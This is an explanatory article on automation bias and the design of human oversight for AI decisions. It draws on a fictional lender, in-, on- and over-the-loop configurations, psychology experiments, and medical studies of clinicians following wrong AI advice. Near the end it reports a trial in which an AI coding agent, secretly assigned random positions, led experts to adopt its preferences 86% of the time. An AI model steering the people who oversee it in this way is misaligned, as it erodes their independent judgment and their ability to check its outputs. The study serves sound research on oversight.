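# Automation bias and the design of human oversight for AI decisions

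## What human oversight of an automated decision is

Human oversight of an automated decision means having people monitor what a computer system decides or recommends, and correct or stop it when it goes wrong. Hospitals, banks, welfare offices and armed forces use it, and a growing number of laws require it. Its best-known weakness is automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's output over other evidence, including evidence that contradicts it. This bias can lead people to approve the system's mistakes while others believe the decisions are being checked.

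In a fictional example, a consumer lender receives 10,000 loan applications a month. An AI system reads each application and recommends approval or refusal. A reviewer, the person whose job is to check, approve, correct or stop the AI's decisions, must confirm each recommendation before the lender acts on it. The AI is wrong in 4% of cases, or 400 a month, and nothing on the reviewer's screen distinguishes these from the 9,600 correct recommendations.

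Here, a recommendation counts as wrong if a careful loan officer, with the whole file, the lender's own rules and plenty of time, would have decided the other way. Later repayment is a poorer test, because some sound loans are not repaid and nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

### Errors that come from trusting the system

If the lender's reviewers confirm everything, all 400 mistakes reach applicants. Those mistakes take two forms.

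A reviewer makes a commission error by following wrong automated advice. Suppose the AI recommends refusing an applicant because a credit record shows an unpaid debt, but the file also holds a letter from the creditor confirming that the applicant paid it in March. The reviewer has both documents open and still confirms the refusal.

A reviewer makes an omission error when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Suppose the lender's AI also puts a warning on applications whose documents look false. One application includes a payslip from a firm that closed two years ago, but no warning appears. The reviewer would have telephoned the employer if they had seen a warning, but instead they approve the loan.

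Automation complacency is watching an automated system less closely than its real chance of failure warrants. A reviewer who read whole files in the first week but reads only the AI's summaries by the third month has become complacent if the AI still errs 4% of the time. Lighter checking is reasonable where failures are rare and do little harm, because reviewers' attention costs money. Complacency concerns how closely a person looks, while automation bias concerns how much weight the person gives to the machine's output. The two overlap, and psychologists trace both partly to trust in the machine and partly to the wish to save effort. But automation bias can occur without complacency, as it did when the reviewer looked at the creditor's letter and still deferred to the AI.

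### How a policy can fail in either direction

Over-reliance is accepting AI output that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting AI output that is right. A lender that worries only about over-reliance can easily cause under-reliance.

The catch rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that reviewers correct, and the false override rate is the share of right AI outputs that reviewers wrongly change. Suppose a lender's AI makes 10,000 recommendations in a month, 400 of them wrong. The lender tells reviewers to be sceptical, and they catch half of the mistakes, leaving 200. Their scepticism also leads them to overturn 3% of the 9,600 right recommendations, which adds 288 mistakes. The lender ends the month with 488 wrong decisions, 88 more than without any review.

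In general, with a catch rate *c* and a false override rate *f*, review reduces the number of errors only if 400 × *c* is greater than 9,600 × *f*, so *f* must stay below *c*/24. For reviewers who catch half of the mistakes, the ceiling is about 2%. A better AI makes the ceiling lower. If the system were wrong in only 1% of cases, there would be 99 right recommendations for every wrong one, and the same reviewers would do net harm once they overturned more than about 0.5% of the right ones. (The sum treats every mistake as equally bad. A lender may have good reason to weigh a wrongful refusal differently from a bad loan.)

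A general instruction to reviewers to trust or distrust the AI is therefore unsound. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call the goal appropriate reliance: people step in on erroneous outputs and leave sound ones alone. In its most demanding form, the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. But the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's own privacy watchdog, lists the belief that human-machine combinations simply work better among the flawed assumptions about oversight in its briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). People may over-rely on a system they cannot interpret, or hesitate over it, and the EDPS warns that both make errors more likely.

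### In, on and over the loop

Writers on oversight usually classify it by where the person stands relative to a "loop", the cycle in which the system takes in information and acts on it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to three fields. In aviation, the person is there to prevent unintended harm. In autonomous weapons, the person authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning, the person's responses are used for further training. A lender that promises "a human in the loop" might mean any of these, so it helps to describe what the reviewer does.

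A human reviewer in the loop approves each decision. At the lender, the reviewer opens an application, sees the system's recommendation, and confirms or changes it before the applicant hears the decision.

A reviewer on the loop monitors the system and steps in when needed. The AI approves or refuses cases on its own, while the reviewer watches the decisions on a screen as the AI makes them and pulls out any that look odd.

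A person over the loop sets the rules and reviews overall results. The lender's head of credit might cap the size of the loans the AI can approve, then read the refusal rates for each region once a month, without opening any applications.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a person "in the loop" from one "on the loop" by what happens if the person does nothing. If the person is in the loop, no decision is issued, whereas if they are on the loop, the decision is issued anyway. The two arrangements can look almost identical on screen. If the lender's system waits for a click before sending each letter, the reviewer is in the loop, and letters pile up when the reviewer is off sick. If the system holds each letter for 24 hours and then sends it unless someone objects, the reviewer is on the loop, and the same absence means that letters go out unread.

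The terms for the third position are less settled. Baum and Laux treat periodic audits and setting rules in advance as other kinds of on-the-loop control. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) follows EU guidelines from 2019 in using "human-in-command" for the person with ultimate authority over a system, which is close to "over the loop".

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates in-the-loop control as the strongest and the slowest, and warns that it turns into rubber-stamping at high volume. At five minutes a file, confirming every recommendation would take the lender's staff more than 800 hours a month. On-the-loop control preserves the speed of automation but depends on human vigilance, which fades. Over-the-loop control can handle any volume, but harm to individuals is discovered late. For example, the head of credit may learn only in April which applicants the AI wrongly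 refused in March.

One person can also hold several positions at once. Baum and Laux give the example of a driver in a partly autonomous car. The car changes lanes only when the driver confirms, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could intervene, though the driver may be able to adjust the braking thresholds beforehand. Whether a human is in the loop therefore depends on which decision is meant. The lender's reviewers are in the loop for loan decisions, but if an automatic fraud screen discards some applications before any reviewer sees them, the reviewers have no position in those decisions.

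Gaube and colleagues define oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene to reduce its risks, and they judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Baum and Laux point out that someone who must click "approve" on every case, but does so without exercising judgement, is in the loop without overseeing anything. They add that a well-prepared person on the loop may protect people better than a perfunctory one in it. In-the-loop control therefore shouldn't automatically rank highest. The EDPS similarly holds that a process is in effect automated if an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. By that standard, a lender's decisions are in effect automated if its reviewers confirm all 10,000 recommendations by reflex.

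### The human-AI configuration

The reviewer's position is one part of a human-AI configuration, the arrangement that determines what the AI does, what people do, in what order and with what authority. The term appears in NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a voluntary guide from the US standards agency, which is now revising it. NIST describes configurations ranging from fully autonomous to fully manual. The AI may decide by itself, defer to a human expert, or give a human decision-maker an additional opinion. NIST adds that some systems may not need human oversight, such as a model that improves video compression.

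A year later the agency used the same words more narrowly. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), the companion volume on generative AI, makes "Human-AI Configuration" the name of a category of risk, which covers automation bias and over-reliance as well as aversion to algorithms and emotional entanglement with them. For someone writing a policy the broader sense is more useful, because it names a thing that the organisation can design. At the lender it settles at least four choices:

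- Who decides. The reviewer may make the decision with the AI as adviser, or the AI may decide and leave the reviewer a veto. The lender could also split the work, so that the AI approves small loans alone and passes the rest to a person.
- Who sees what first. The reviewer may meet the AI's recommendation before opening the file, or may record a judgement and only then see the AI's.
- Who can stop the system. Changing one recommendation is a different power from switching the AI off for the afternoon.
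- Who answers for the result. It could be the reviewer who clicked, the manager who set the workload, the executive who bought the system or the firm that built it.

Baum and Laux explain why the order in which people see information matters. They distinguish people who could have formed the same judgement independently from people whose judgement depends on the system's own picture of the case. A reviewer who reads the payslips and bank statements belongs to the first group. One who reads only the AI's summary of them has moved towards the second, and is less able to notice if the summary is wrong.

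The choices can also have more than one answer, because oversight often needs several people, some more closely involved in the individual case than others. Gaube and colleagues describe three layers of oversight with examples from a hospital. A radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. A system designer watches for a decline in the model's performance over many cases, which the radiologist may never see, and eventually retrains the model. A compliance officer orders a retraining based on patients' reports.

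### What oversight is for

A lender must know what it wants from its reviewers before it can choose among configurations. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) finds that policymakers rarely specify what they want from the person they put into an automated decision. The paper identifies nine reasons for including a person, several of them unrelated to accuracy. The four most relevant to the lender are fewer errors, fair treatment, accountability and the power to stop the system, and an arrangement can serve one of these but fail another.

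The most familiar purpose of human oversight is to reduce errors. Crootof and colleagues describe MIDAS, a system that Michigan's unemployment insurance agency used to accuse people of fraud. The agency sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not monitor, and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds if they did not answer. A later audit found that 93% of the purely automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those in which a human reviewer had taken part. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap is only a rough guide to what the reviewers contributed. To settle a lawsuit, the state then committed to involving a person in every fraud determination.

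Fair treatment is a separate aim from reducing errors, because an error count doesn't show who the errors harm. The EDPS describes an experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some participants saw recommendations from an AI system, either one designed to mitigate bias or one that was not, and others saw none. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. At the invented lender, reviewers with the same priorities might catch wrong approvals, which lose the company money, and let wrong refusals stand. That would lower the error rate without helping the applicants whom the AI wrongly turned away.

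Accountability means that somebody answers for the decision. Crootof and colleagues accept that this can be legitimate if the person has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Without those, the reviewer becomes what M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for an outcome they could not have changed. After the collision of the US Navy ship McCain, in which a confusing touchscreen steering system played a part, the Navy charged the captain with homicide and then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns against such scapegoating because these set-ups often fail for reasons outside the person's control. Printing a reviewer's name on every loan refusal tells applicants whom to complain to, but it does not make the refusals more correct.

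The power to stop the system matters when the system as a whole is at fault. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. The lender could face the same problem on a smaller scale if a software update made its AI read annual incomes as monthly ones. Each reviewer would see a few strange recommendations and fix them one at a time, but the rest would go out unless someone had the authority to halt the system. Conversely, a manager who can switch off the system but cannot see individual files can stop a system-wide failure, yet will correct none of the 400 ordinary mistakes.

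Some of the other purposes can conflict with accuracy. A refused applicant may want a person to have considered the case, as a matter of dignity, whether or not that person judges it better than the machine. A regulator may want people in the process because they slow it down, and a profession may want them there to protect its jobs. Crootof and colleagues also describe a "stand-in" role, in which the person is there only to show that something has been done about the risks of automation. They suspect that many humans in the loop now serve this purpose. A lender whose policy requires only that a person review every decision could not tell whether its own reviewers are among them.

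## Why people come to over-trust automated systems

Reviewers who approve a machine's mistakes often know that it makes mistakes. Since the early 1990s, psychologists have tested pilots, students and doctors with automated aids that fail at planned moments, and recorded what people look at and what they do. They have found that the errors have several causes, some of which have little to do with trust in the machine. Most of the early experiments used students in simulators, so they are better evidence of how the errors arise than of how often a loan officer, for example, would make them.

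### Attention moves to other work

People with several tasks tend to neglect the one that a machine seems to be handling. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that they then miss the machine's failures. Forty people flew a simple flight simulation on a PC in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch whatever the routine missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected was constant for some participants, either low or high, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for the others.

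After about 20 minutes, participants whose automated routine had constant reliability were detecting substantially fewer of its failures than those whose routine alternated in reliability. Some of the constant routines were consistently unreliable, so people seem to over-trust a machine when it behaves the same way for long enough, even if it performs poorly. Competing work also mattered, because when monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently and variations in the routine's reliability made no difference.

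At the lender, the equivalent would be a reviewer who also answers applicants' phone calls. The reviewer would focus on the calls because they vary, while the AI's recommendations look much the same from hour to hour.

Parasuraman and Manzey's later review of this research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), gave attention the central role in both complacency and automation bias. They found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias even in people with only one task, such as reading scans for cancer or interpreting heart traces. Taking the telephone away from the lender's reviewers would probably help, but they could still defer to the AI even with no other task.

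### Advice replaces the search for evidence

Checking evidence takes effort, which people can avoid by accepting a recommendation. Kathleen Mosier and colleagues showed this in 1992 with pilots in a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist wrongly advised the pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning. Jovchevski and colleagues report that 75% of them did so, although other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake.

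Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published a larger experiment in 1999, and *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes its full design. Eighty students worked through a simulated flight in which they had to press a button in response to each of 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had only their instruments. The other half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong and that the instruments never were. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for six others.

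Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to flag, an average of 2.44 out of six, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid followed its wrong instructions 65% of the time, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Students still did better overall with the aid, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 without it. The aid prevented many ordinary errors and introduced a smaller number of new ones, which is roughly the trade-off the lender accepts when it buys its AI.

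The experiment did not show whether the students had looked at the gauges and discounted them or had never looked. To find out, Skitka gave 200 other students written scenarios about an aircraft, a car and a nuclear power plant. In each, a computer and a set of gauges disagreed, and the text stated how reliable each one was. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average choices in the three scenarios were 0.01, −0.01 and 0.04. Students who were shown both sources had no general preference for the computer and mostly chose whichever was more reliable. Skitka concluded that the students in the flight simulation had failed to look at the gauges.

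That inference is reasonable but not certain, because a written scenario that states the reliability figures is much easier than a live task. When one source in the scenarios recommended doing something and the other recommended doing nothing, people leaned towards action, whether the advice to act came from the computer or the gauges. The aid's wrong instructions in the flight simulation always called for action, so a readiness to act may explain some of the 65%.

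In another of Skitka's experiments, 144 students did the flight task alone or in pairs. Having a second crew member made no difference to either kind of error, and neither did telling students that they must verify the aid's advice or putting the word "Verify" on every message. Explaining omission and commission errors to the students beforehand reduced commission errors from an average of 3.84 out of six to 2.59, but did not change omission errors. Parasuraman and Manzey state in their review that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The two findings are compatible, because students who had heard the explanation still followed 43% of the aid's wrong instructions.

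### Rare errors are easier to miss

The more accurate a system is, the less often its reviewers see an error, and people are worse at finding things that rarely appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task resembling baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. After many pictures without a tool, they gave up searching sooner.

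Researchers later disagreed about what kind of mistake this was. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people take back a hasty answer, and most of the extra misses disappeared. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) replied in *Even in Correctable Search, Some Types of Rare Targets Are Frequently Missed* that the effect persisted with more realistic baggage images. These percentages come from searching images, so they don't carry over to the lender's loan files, but its reviewers also have to find rare targets, with one wrong recommendation for every 24 sound ones.

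Whether people over-trust automated advice seems to depend heavily on whether they have seen the system fail. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) trained 88 engineering students to supervise the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. An automated aid diagnosed each fault, and the students could check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow meters and graphs. After either five or 20 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one. Nine of the 44 students who had never seen it fail followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had seen one failure at the start of the session. The number of correct diagnoses beforehand made no significant difference.

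### Practice and awareness fade

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation." Designers automate a task partly because people are unreliable at it, then rely on a person to take over when the automation fails. By then the person has had little recent practice and has lost situation awareness, which here means perceiving and understanding what the system is doing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* restates the central irony that the more the system can do, the less ready its operator is to step in when it matters most.

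Manzey and colleagues later tested part of Bainbridge's argument in another experiment on the life-support simulation, with 56 students in four groups. The first group had no aid. The second had an aid that diagnosed faults, the third had one that also listed the necessary actions, and the fourth had one that carried out the whole repair once the student confirmed it. All the students then went back to working by hand.

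Students in the first three groups got better with practice at keeping the system stable during a repair. Those whose aid did the repairs for them did not improve as much, although they learned to diagnose faults as well as everyone else. Their skills suffered only in the part of the job that the machine had taken over completely. The effect was modest, but the session lasted only a few hours, and Manzey and colleagues warn that effects which build up over months or years in a workplace may be larger. Jovchevski and colleagues rank the erosion of skills among the most worrying effects of automation and note extensive evidence of it in aviation and medicine.

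Suppose a reviewer at the lender has confirmed the AI's recommendations for two years without once working out an applicant's disposable income from bank statements. The AI then misreads the accounts of a self-employed plumber with an irregular income. The reviewer is now slower at the calculation than a newly trained recruit, and less likely to notice that the AI's figure is odd. Checking now takes this reviewer more effort, which is a further reason to skip it.

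### When skipping the check makes sense for the reviewer

All of this can make reviewers sound careless, but a sensible person might skip most checks. Let *p* be the chance that the AI is wrong about a file, *c* the chance that a check reveals the error, *L* the reviewer's own loss if the error gets through, and *k* the cost of checking. A reviewer who considers only their own time checks when

*p* × *c* × *L* > *k*

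(If the reviewer checks every file and corrects whatever the checks reveal, *c* is the catch rate.)

The lender's AI is wrong in 4% of cases. Suppose a check takes three minutes and finds half of the errors, and each missed error causes the reviewer an hour of trouble, including a complaint to answer and an awkward talk with a manager. A check then saves the reviewer 0.04 × 0.5 × 60 = 1.2 minutes on average, less than the three minutes it takes, so the reviewer skips it. Over a month's 10,000 applications, checking every case would take the reviewers 500 hours and save them 200 hours of trouble.

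As the AI improves, the reviewer has even less reason to check. At a 1% error rate, a check prevents an average loss of 0.3 minutes. For a check to break even, a missed error would have to waste 150 minutes of the reviewer's time at a 4% error rate, and 600 minutes at 1%.

The calculation is quite different for the applicant. If each missed error loses an applicant the equivalent of 20 hours, through fresh applications and a more expensive loan elsewhere, the same three-minute check is worth 24 minutes to them. The lender may also lose a lot through bad debts or regulators' fines. *L* includes none of these losses unless the lender finds a way to add them. A reviewer can therefore act reasonably in their own interest while the review fails everyone else.

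Several of the experiments fit this account. In Skitka's written scenarios, where consulting the gauges took no effort, people no longer preferred the computer. Manzey and colleagues' students checked almost everything when a fault was simple to verify, but those with the most automated aid checked less thoroughly when verification was laborious. What reviewers are accountable for also matters. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a study by Skitka and others from 2000 in which people made fewer omission and commission errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Making them accountable for steering, a different part of the task, did not reduce these errors.

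But reviewers have to estimate *p*, and skipping checks distorts their estimate. Manzey and colleagues describe a loop in which each correct diagnosis raises trust, higher trust reduces checking, and less checking usually brings no penalty. At the lender, most wrongly refused applicants never find out that the AI misread their file, so the reviewer doesn't hear about these errors and assumes the AI was right. The formula also treats every file alike, but a reviewer who knew that the AI made more errors with self-employed applicants might find it worthwhile to check those files and skip the rest.

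People also defer to automated systems because disagreeing can harm them professionally. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think risk-assessment tools were particularly reliable but preferred to use them because this lowered their own professional risk. Doctors who depart from the recommendations of NarxCare, an American system that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs, may be flagged as overprescribers. A lender creates a milder form of this pressure if it requires a written justification for every override but not for confirmations. Jovchevski and colleagues do not count such deference as automation bias, because the person may not trust the machine at all, but the effect on the applicant is the same.

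### Evidence unseen and evidence set aside

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak and strong automation bias, which can lead to the same commission error. In weak automation bias, a person follows the machine, or its silence, without consulting contrary evidence that was readily accessible. For example, a reviewer might confirm a refusal without opening the creditor's letter, which would have shown that the applicant had paid the debt. In strong automation bias, the person has attended to the contrary evidence and follows the machine anyway, as when a reviewer reads the letter, understands it and still confirms the refusal.

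Jovchevski and colleagues regard the weak form as negligence and the strong form as deference, treating the machine's judgement as more authoritative than one's own simply because it comes from the machine. They do not count it as negligence when workload or poor design put the evidence out of practical reach. Spending three minutes on one file is plainly feasible, but 500 hours a month is feasible only if the lender has hired people to do the work. If it has not, the negligence is mostly the lender's.

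Some doubt that the strong form exists. They suggest that people who abandon their own judgement may have been unsure of it, in which case deferring to a system with a good record was rational. Jovchevski and colleagues respond with the example of a loan officer who thinks a small business is probably creditworthy but isn't confident. An AI labels the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the AI's training data included too few gig-economy workers and that this applicant has the irregular income typical of such work, but defers because the AI is usually right.

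The example works because the officer has a specific reason to distrust the AI about this applicant. Without one, an unsure officer may be right to defer to a system that is correct 96% of the time, even if it turns out to be wrong in that case, so a bad outcome alone doesn't prove bias.

Some experimental evidence supports the strong form. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2024 trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues, in which players judged from a partner's record whether the partner would cooperate. Among players who had concluded that the partner very likely would not, 6% chose to cooperate anyway. When advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged cooperation, 44% did, whereas advice from a human expert had no significant effect. Their other main example, *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), is less convincing. It found that wrong AI advice replaced a pathologist's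 correct earlier estimate in 7% of cases, but the two estimates were at least two weeks apart, so the pathologists may not have remembered the first.

Manzey and colleagues came closest to counting how often each type of automation bias occurs. Eleven of their 88 students followed the aid's final diagnosis, which was wrong, and the experimenters immediately stopped the simulation to ask what they had seen. Six had not opened all the readings they needed, which is weak bias. One had opened them all and could report that they contradicted the aid, but had followed it anyway and could not clearly explain why. The other four had opened every necessary reading, according to the computer's log, but could not correctly recall what was there. Three of them remembered a normal nitrogen flow when the screen had shown a much lower one.

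Manzey and colleagues call this looking but not seeing. It probably happened in the earlier experiment too, where 11 of the 18 students who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened everything they needed. The students who followed it spent no longer on the readings that contradicted the aid than on ordinary ones, whereas those who caught the mistake slowed down. With such small numbers, the proportions are only suggestive, but they give the lender a reason not to treat a record of opened documents as proof that somebody read them.

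The remedy depends on which of these has happened. For weak bias, it is to bring the contrary evidence to the reviewer, make it quicker to check, or give the reviewer a larger stake in the result. A reviewer who looks without seeing needs a task that requires taking in the evidence. Neither approach will help much if the reviewer has already understood the creditor's letter and deferred to the machine anyway. That reviewer needs a reason to doubt the machine in this case, and enough standing to act on the doubt. Jovchevski and colleagues propose two devices for this purpose, "reflection machines", which prompt users to think critically about a recommendation, and "defeaters", which signal that a particular output may be unreliable. They expect both to reduce weak bias as well.

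### Whether the cause is simply too much trust

Research supports the everyday explanation that people trust machines too much. Parasuraman and Manzey emphasize attention but also attribute complacency and automation bias to overtrust. In a 1998 experiment by Dijkstra and colleagues, 84 students read identical advice and rated it more objective and rational if they believed it came from a computer system. Dzindolet and colleagues found in 2002 that explaining why an aid might err increased people's trust in it, even after they had learned that the aid made twice as many errors as they did.

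Skitka's results fit this explanation less well. After the flight simulation, students estimated the aid's accuracy at about 81%, below the true figure of 94%. Yet they had followed 65% of its wrong instructions, even though they knew that the instruments were always right. They gave the estimates afterwards, so they may have trusted the aid more during the flight. However, students who believed that the aid improved their accuracy made more errors of both kinds. So did those who said that it had let them offload responsibility, which is different from having a high opinion of the aid.

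Trust and behaviour also diverged in Manzey and colleagues' second experiment. After the aid failed early on, students' ratings of their trust in it fell sharply, then recovered over about 20 correct diagnoses. Their checking did not decline as their trust returned, and they continued to open about 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% among students who had not seen a failure. This suggests that trust alone did not determine how much they checked.

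Part of the disagreement is about what "overtrust" means. Jovchevski and colleagues define it as reliance beyond what a system's abilities warrant, and they judge it by whether people's decisions are correct. By that definition, nearly every case of over-reliance counts as overtrust, so overtrust can't explain over-reliance. Researchers can test whether it does only if they measure trust separately from reliance, as Manzey and colleagues did with their ratings.

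Skitka and colleagues' work suggests that trust in automation matters most when people can easily check its advice. Jovchevski and colleagues report that in an early study, where all the relevant information was easy to see, believing that computers are superior strongly predicted whether people followed advice that contradicted that information. In the 2000 study, the same belief was only weakly related to commission errors. Skitka and colleagues argue that once information is harder to obtain, attention and effort matter much more than opinions about the machine. At the lender, a reviewer's faith in the AI would then matter most when the creditor's letter is already open on the screen. If the letter is on page 40 of an attachment, even a reviewer who has a low opinion of the AI may never reach it.

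## How often reviewers follow wrong AI advice

To measure how often people follow wrong advice, researchers need to know what those people would have decided without it. The most direct method is to have each person judge a case alone, then again after seeing the AI's answer. The researchers count the cases in which the person was right at first but switched to the AI's wrong answer. Medical researchers call this accepting a negative consultation. In a positive consultation, the person switches from a wrong answer to the AI's right one.

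### Why agreement with the AI does not show bias

Counting how often reviewers agree with the AI is easier, but it is a poor measure of how well they review. Of the lender's 10,000 monthly recommendations, 400 are wrong. Perfect reviewers would override exactly those 400 and agree with the other 96%. Reviewers who catch half of the wrong recommendations and wrongly change 2% of the right ones would also agree with the AI about 96% of the time, because they would override 200 wrong recommendations and 192 right ones. But they would leave the lender with 392 wrong decisions a month, made up of the 200 errors they missed and the 192 they introduced.

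Reviewers can agree with a wrong AI recommendation because they made the same mistake independently. For example, a reviewer who confirms the wrongful refusal of a loan to a self-employed plumber may have misread the plumber's irregular income without any influence from the AI. To distinguish that mistake from automation bias, the lender would need to know what the reviewer decided before seeing the AI's answer, or what similar reviewers decided without ever seeing it.

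Published rates also depend on what researchers divide by. Suppose an AI is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases. Reviewers working alone would get 80 of those 100 right, but they switch to the AI's wrong answer in 20 of the 80. The rate is 2% of all cases, 20% of the cases the AI got wrong, or 25% of the cases the AI got wrong and reviewers alone would have got right. The 25% figure best describes how persuasive wrong advice is. The 2% figure would fall if the AI made fewer errors, even if the remaining errors misled reviewers just as often.

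### Pathologists and the pull of a number

The 7% rate that Rosbach and colleagues found among pathologists is a percentage of all cases. Their 28 participants, most with more than 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and later with an AI's estimate. Some genetic tests need a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so they counted an answer as right if it fell on the correct side of that threshold. An overestimate can lead a laboratory to test a sample with too little tumour DNA and wrongly report that a mutation is absent.

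In 67 of the 560 assessments made with the AI, participants changed their answer to agree with it. They replaced a wrong answer with a right one 29 times and a right answer with a wrong one 38 times, and those 38 are 7% of the 560. Because the 560 include many cases in which the AI was right, wrong advice must have overturned right judgements more than 7% of the time. Rosbach and colleagues note that an earlier review by Goddard and others found rates of 6% to 11% in other medical fields.

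Estimates were still more accurate on average with the AI. Without time pressure, participants' average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. This is compatible with the 38 harmful changes, because a large improvement on one image can outweigh a small move to the wrong side of the 25% line on another. However, everyone worked alone first, and no group repeated the task without the AI, so practice may explain part of the improvement, and some estimates near 25% would probably have crossed the line on a second look anyway.

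Rosbach and colleagues also measured anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to a piece of information one has been shown, often the first. A standard measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 20%, the AI's figure is 40% and the pathologist settles on 30%, the weight given to the AI's advice is 0.5. If the true figure is 22%, the pathologist has made a commission error by crossing the 25% line, despite moving only halfway towards the AI's figure.

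In a statistical model of all the estimates, the pathologists' own first answer had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. Weighting the two about equally can be reasonable, since averaging two independent and equally good estimates gives each a weight of one half. The pathologists could partly tell good advice from bad, but bad advice still influenced them. The AI's weight was 0.74 when its estimate was closer to the truth than the pathologist's own, and 0.30 when it was further away.

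Participants had a ten-second countdown for half the images. Harmful changes occurred in 19 of 280 assessments both with and without the countdown. But under time pressure, the average weight participants gave the AI's estimate, on a slightly different scale, rose from 0.48 to 0.54, and the average error in the harmful cases rose from 19 to 28 percentage points. The difference in error size is tentative because each condition had only 19 harmful cases.

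### Larger effects among other clinicians

An experiment with mammograms found much stronger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. The researchers chose the suggested ratings themselves, but the radiologists believed they came from a new AI product. To build confidence, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

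| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with right advice | Correct ratings with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare right advice with wrong advice, so each gap includes both the help from right advice and the harm from wrong advice. They don't show how many ratings the radiologists would have got right without advice. The lender's AI is also wrong far less often than 12 times in 40.

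A simulated diagnostic study with 223 healthcare professionals did compare both kinds of advice with a baseline. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, right advice raised the probability of an accurate decision tenfold, while wrong advice pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline. (The tenfold figure presumably refers to odds, since a probability can rise tenfold only if it starts at 10% or less.)

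Rosbach and colleagues used a model that detects cells, and Dratsch and colleagues used invented ratings. A language model can also explain its diagnosis in fluent prose, which might make a wrong answer more persuasive. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this concern plausible but reports no direct test of it among the studies it found. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) notes that research on doctors using language models has mostly examined whether diagnoses are correct and neglected how explanations influence the doctor. The percentages from image reading are therefore a weak guide to how often a doctor would follow a language model's wrong diagnosis.

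### Experts who adopt an agent's preferences

Many professional decisions have no single right answer, so researchers cannot count errors, but they can test whether the AI determines the choice. *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), published by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports such a test with an AI agent, a system that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps.

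*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, describes a randomised trial with 50 professionals trained in estimating cause and effect from data. Each worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to judge whether an advice programme for farms was effective and whether a fictional cooperative should expand or end it. The analysis involved four choices, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. For each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news report on the study, adds that hidden instructions told the agent to argue honestly and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

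Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Those who had taken a side before hearing the agent's view were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed.

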